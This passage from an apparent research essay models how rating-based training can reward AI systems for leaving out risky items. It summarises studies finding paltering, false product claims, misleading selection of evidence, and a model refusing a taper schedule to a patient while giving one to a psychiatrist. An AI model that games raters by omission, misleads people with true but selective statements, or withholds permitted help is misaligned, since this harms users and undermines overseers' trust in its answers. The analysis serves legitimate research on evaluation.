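The numbers in this illustration are invented. We assume that raters score each plan separately, that every objection lowers the score by the same amount, and that including a sound test avoids a penalty but earns no extra credit. We also assume that the system sometimes includes the test, since training can't make an answer less common if the system never gives it.

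The threshold varies widely across measured catch rates. The twelve radiologists who checked emergency reports caught 62% of omissions and 65% of other errors. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that puts the threshold at 95%, so ratings like theirs would give a system almost no reason to leave things out. Several of the ordinary AI judges of clinical notes flagged notes with omissions about as often as correct ones, so the threshold there is close to zero.

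The model also suggests that as a system improves, it would still have an incentive to leave out the risks it handles worst. On familiar steps it makes fewer errors, so p falls below the threshold and the incentive disappears. The incentive also weakens when errors are harder to catch. If c falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold rises from 27% to 60%, and the system does better to attempt the test and let some of its mistakes go unnoticed.

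Sometimes a system should leave an item out. For example, a restore test that overwrites the live database is worse than no test. If an error does twice as much harm as an omission, the company is better off without the test when the chance of an error is above 50%. If the chance is between 27% and 50%, training on ratings would lead the system to leave out a test that the company should want it to attempt.

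A developer could correct for this by penalising omissions more heavily. In the example, raters catch errors three times as often as omissions, so tripling the penalty for each omission they notice brings the threshold back to 100%. But when raters wrongly report an omission in a complete plan, that mistake would also do three times as much damage.

### What happens when training scores only what is there

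The incentive to leave things out is strongest when the scorer checks only the statements in an answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), researchers had a language model write ten answers to each request and scored their factuality with an automatic tool. The more factual answers tended to be shorter because they left out doubtful statements. Training the model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers then made its answers much shorter. The tool measured only whether the included statements were correct, so this effect did not depend on a rater failing to notice omissions.

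A similar argument applies to safety training. If a developer penalises dangerous advice heavily but barely penalises missing advice, a system will score well by withholding advice whenever it is unsure. *IatroBench* tested this with pairs of medical questions that described nearly the same case, one from a patient and one from a doctor.

In one pair, a patient had taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years and had ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and the patient could not see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 warned the patient about the danger of stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get another prescription, but in all five answers it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule in all five answers, so it had the information it withheld from the patient.

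Five models followed this pattern on average. The researcher had also listed the actions a good answer should include and marked those likely to conflict with safety training. The models covered 82% of the marked actions when a doctor asked and 69% when a patient did. For the other actions, the figures were 73% and 71%.

These results fit the argument, but they don't show that ratings caused the omissions. A developer may want its system to tell patients less than doctors, and the two versions of each question differed in more than who was asking. The researcher had also predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between their answers to patients and their answers to doctors. That prediction failed, with a correlation of only 0.10 across the five models, though a sample that small can't rule out a link.

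*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing language models before and after training on ratings. The study used two small Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and a simulated shop where customers could see only the prices and had to ask an AI assistant about everything else. The training rewarded the models for customers' immediate satisfaction.

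Paltering means giving someone a misleading impression with statements that are literally true. The paper's example is an adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. After training, the assistant's paltering to customers increased by 57.8%. It also became more harmful. An answer with paltering lowered the value customers got from their choice by 0.89 units on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.49 before training.

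But the assistant also made more errors of commission. Claims without evidence rose by 55.6%. When Llama-3-8b had information that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it said the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. The model with c, o and f can explain both changes. A customer who sees only the price can't catch a false claim or a missing warning, so c is as low as o, and silence has little advantage for the assistant over a pleasing falsehood.

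An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), has similar examples. After training on human feedback, a model got better at picking passages from a text that seemed to support its wrong answer, and human evaluators found the selection convincing. The reader sees true quotations and has to notice that other passages contradict them.

### Why longer answers often win

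Raters tend to push AI systems toward longer answers, although training that rewarded only omissions would make answers shorter and shorter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people choose longer answers more often than shorter ones, and that training on their choices greatly amplifies a slight preference for length.

The size of the preference for longer answers varies. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

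Raters may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, which can contain more information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that researchers can best understand this preference by separating how desirable an answer is from how much information it holds. Some raters may simply use length as a shortcut. The French government runs a public website, compar:IA, where people compare answers from two AI systems. The website's report, *compar:IA* (2026), acknowledges that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully.

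A preference for length changes the threshold. Suppose a plan earns a credit b, measured in penalties, for the extra length of a restore test, whether or not the test is right. Leaving the test out then scores better only when

p > (o + b − f) / (c − f).

With the earlier numbers, a credit of 0.1 raises the threshold from 27% to 45%, and a credit of 0.4 raises it to 100%, so a moderate preference for length could cancel the incentive to leave the test out.

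However, the system can get the same credit for length by adding other text. Three paragraphs on the advantages of cloud storage make the plan longer and are unlikely to contain an error. If the system can always add safe text like this, rewarding length no longer favours including the restore test. The result could be a long plan that leaves out the hardest risks, and its length might reassure the rater.

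*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that in side-by-side comparisons of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were longer but tended to score lower for accuracy and harmlessness. These scores do not measure completeness, so the result does not show whether the preferred answers also left out more.

Developers who try to remove the preference for length may also remove a reason to be thorough. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two such corrections. Both weakened the link between length and score but made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices. Its failure rate more than doubled on requests where people favoured the longer answer.

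### When both answers have the same gap

Many raters compare two answers instead of scoring one, which can help them notice an omission. Students who read about a second car, for example, rated the first one more cautiously. But the second answer helps only if it includes what the first one lacks.

In training, both answers often come from the same AI system. If one in ten of its plans includes a restore test, then in 81% of random pairs neither plan has one. In only 18% of pairs does exactly one plan have the test, and only those pairs can teach the system directly about including it.

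Suppose raters notice a missing test 60% of the time when the other plan includes one, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If 10% of the system's plans include the test, raters notice its absence on average 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% of the time. Using that figure for o gives a threshold of 35%. If half of the plans included the test, the average would be 40% and the threshold 64%. These figures are rough because the model assumes separate scores, but they suggest that the problem can reinforce itself. As training makes the test rarer, fewer comparisons expose its absence, and the pressure to include it weakens.

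A developer could get the second plan from a different AI system or a human expert. This would help most if the other writer tends to include different things.

Even when another text includes an item, people don't always use it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 physicians to write treatment plans for difficult cases. For some cases, they could consult an AI system, GPT-5.4. Its help improved their plans, but they often left out its appropriate recommendations. Plans that combined all its recommendations with the physicians' own would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the system's. The physicians may have considered and rejected some of the advice, and they were writing plans rather than comparing them. But the result is a reason to doubt that a rater will always give credit for an item that only one of two answers contains.

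### Scoring completeness

A developer can also catch more omissions by giving the scorer a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. Wu and colleagues did this for medical advice. They based 100 cases on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. The researchers counted an omission when an answer left out an action rated 7 or higher, and a commission when it recommended one rated 3 or lower.

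The AI systems tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Nearly every system was better at avoiding bad recommendations than at including all the necessary ones.

Some of these omissions may reflect a strict rubric, since the AI judge often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many involved counselling and follow-up, which a system might not have treated as part of its task. General-purpose systems did better when instructed to be complete, so they had apparently been leaving out some things they could have included. The same instruction made specialised clinical tools worse, perhaps because they already had detailed instructions.

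When given the list, the AI judge agreed with physicians about whether an answer covered each action about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). If the judge finds missing actions about as reliably as bad ones, the threshold is close to 100% for everything on the list, and a system trained on the judge's scores would gain little by leaving out listed actions.

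For an item that isn't on the list, o may be close to zero. The researchers built their list from the suggestions of eight language models, which physicians then reviewed and rated, so the list may have the same gaps as the answers scored against it. Training on the list would then improve the listed items and leave unlisted items unchanged, or crowd them out of the answer if the system treats length as limited.

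The wording of a rubric can also hide omissions. *IatroBench* had two AI systems score the same answers. One followed a detailed protocol that went through each necessary action, and the other gave a quicker overall score for harm from omissions. Of 551 answers in which the detailed evaluation found such harm, the quicker judge gave 477 a score of zero. Two physicians who used the quicker judge's rubric agreed with that judge about as well as with each other, so replacing the AI judge with a person would not have solved the problem. The researcher blames the rubric, which gives a low harm score to any refusal that directs the patient to help they can use.

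None of these studies compares how many necessary items an AI system includes in its plans or reports before and after training on ratings. The medical studies count omissions in finished systems, which have been through many kinds of training, so they can't isolate the effect of any one kind. The before-and-after results come from small models in a simulated shop and from training on factual accuracy. They show that the choice of score can make selective or shortened answers more common, but raters who reward length or use a good checklist could have the opposite effect.

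### The omissions raters are likeliest to miss

A single catch rate for omissions doesn't show how much the rate differs between them. Suppose three versions of the migration plan each leave out one thing. The first has no step for announcing the downtime to customers, and the second has no restore test. The third doesn't mention that the key to decrypt the backup is stored only on the old machine, which the engineers will wipe a week after the move. The table applies the earlier formula to invented catch rates, with c = 0.6 and f = 0.05 as before.

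| What the plan leaves out | Assumed catch rate | Leaving it out scores better if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the downtime | 50% | 82% |
| Restore test | 20% | 27% |
| Location of the decryption key | 6% | 2% |

Most migration plans announce the downtime, and many templates have a line for it. A rater who expects that line can see when it is empty, much as a radiologist expects to find anything important in a report's conclusion. If the company forgets to announce the downtime, customers complain the same day.

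By contrast, few engineers would think to look for the key, and no standard heading prompts them to. The move can succeed, the shop can run normally, and the rater can award full marks before anyone needs the backup. By the time the company discovers the problem, nobody is likely to connect it with the rating, and the developer may never hear about it.

An unusual item is probably also harder for the system to write correctly, because the system has seen fewer examples. This raises p while the threshold falls, and both changes favour leaving the item out. If the system has never considered including the key, though, ratings can't teach it to leave it out, but they also give it no reason to start including it.

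Researchers could test this by having the same AI system write plans for the same tasks before and after training on ratings, then checking both sets of plans against a list that neither the system nor the raters had seen. If the model is right, the system should most often drop the items that it used to get wrong and whose absence raters seldom noticed. If it drops items regardless of how often it got them wrong, the omissions must have a cause other than the penalty for errors.
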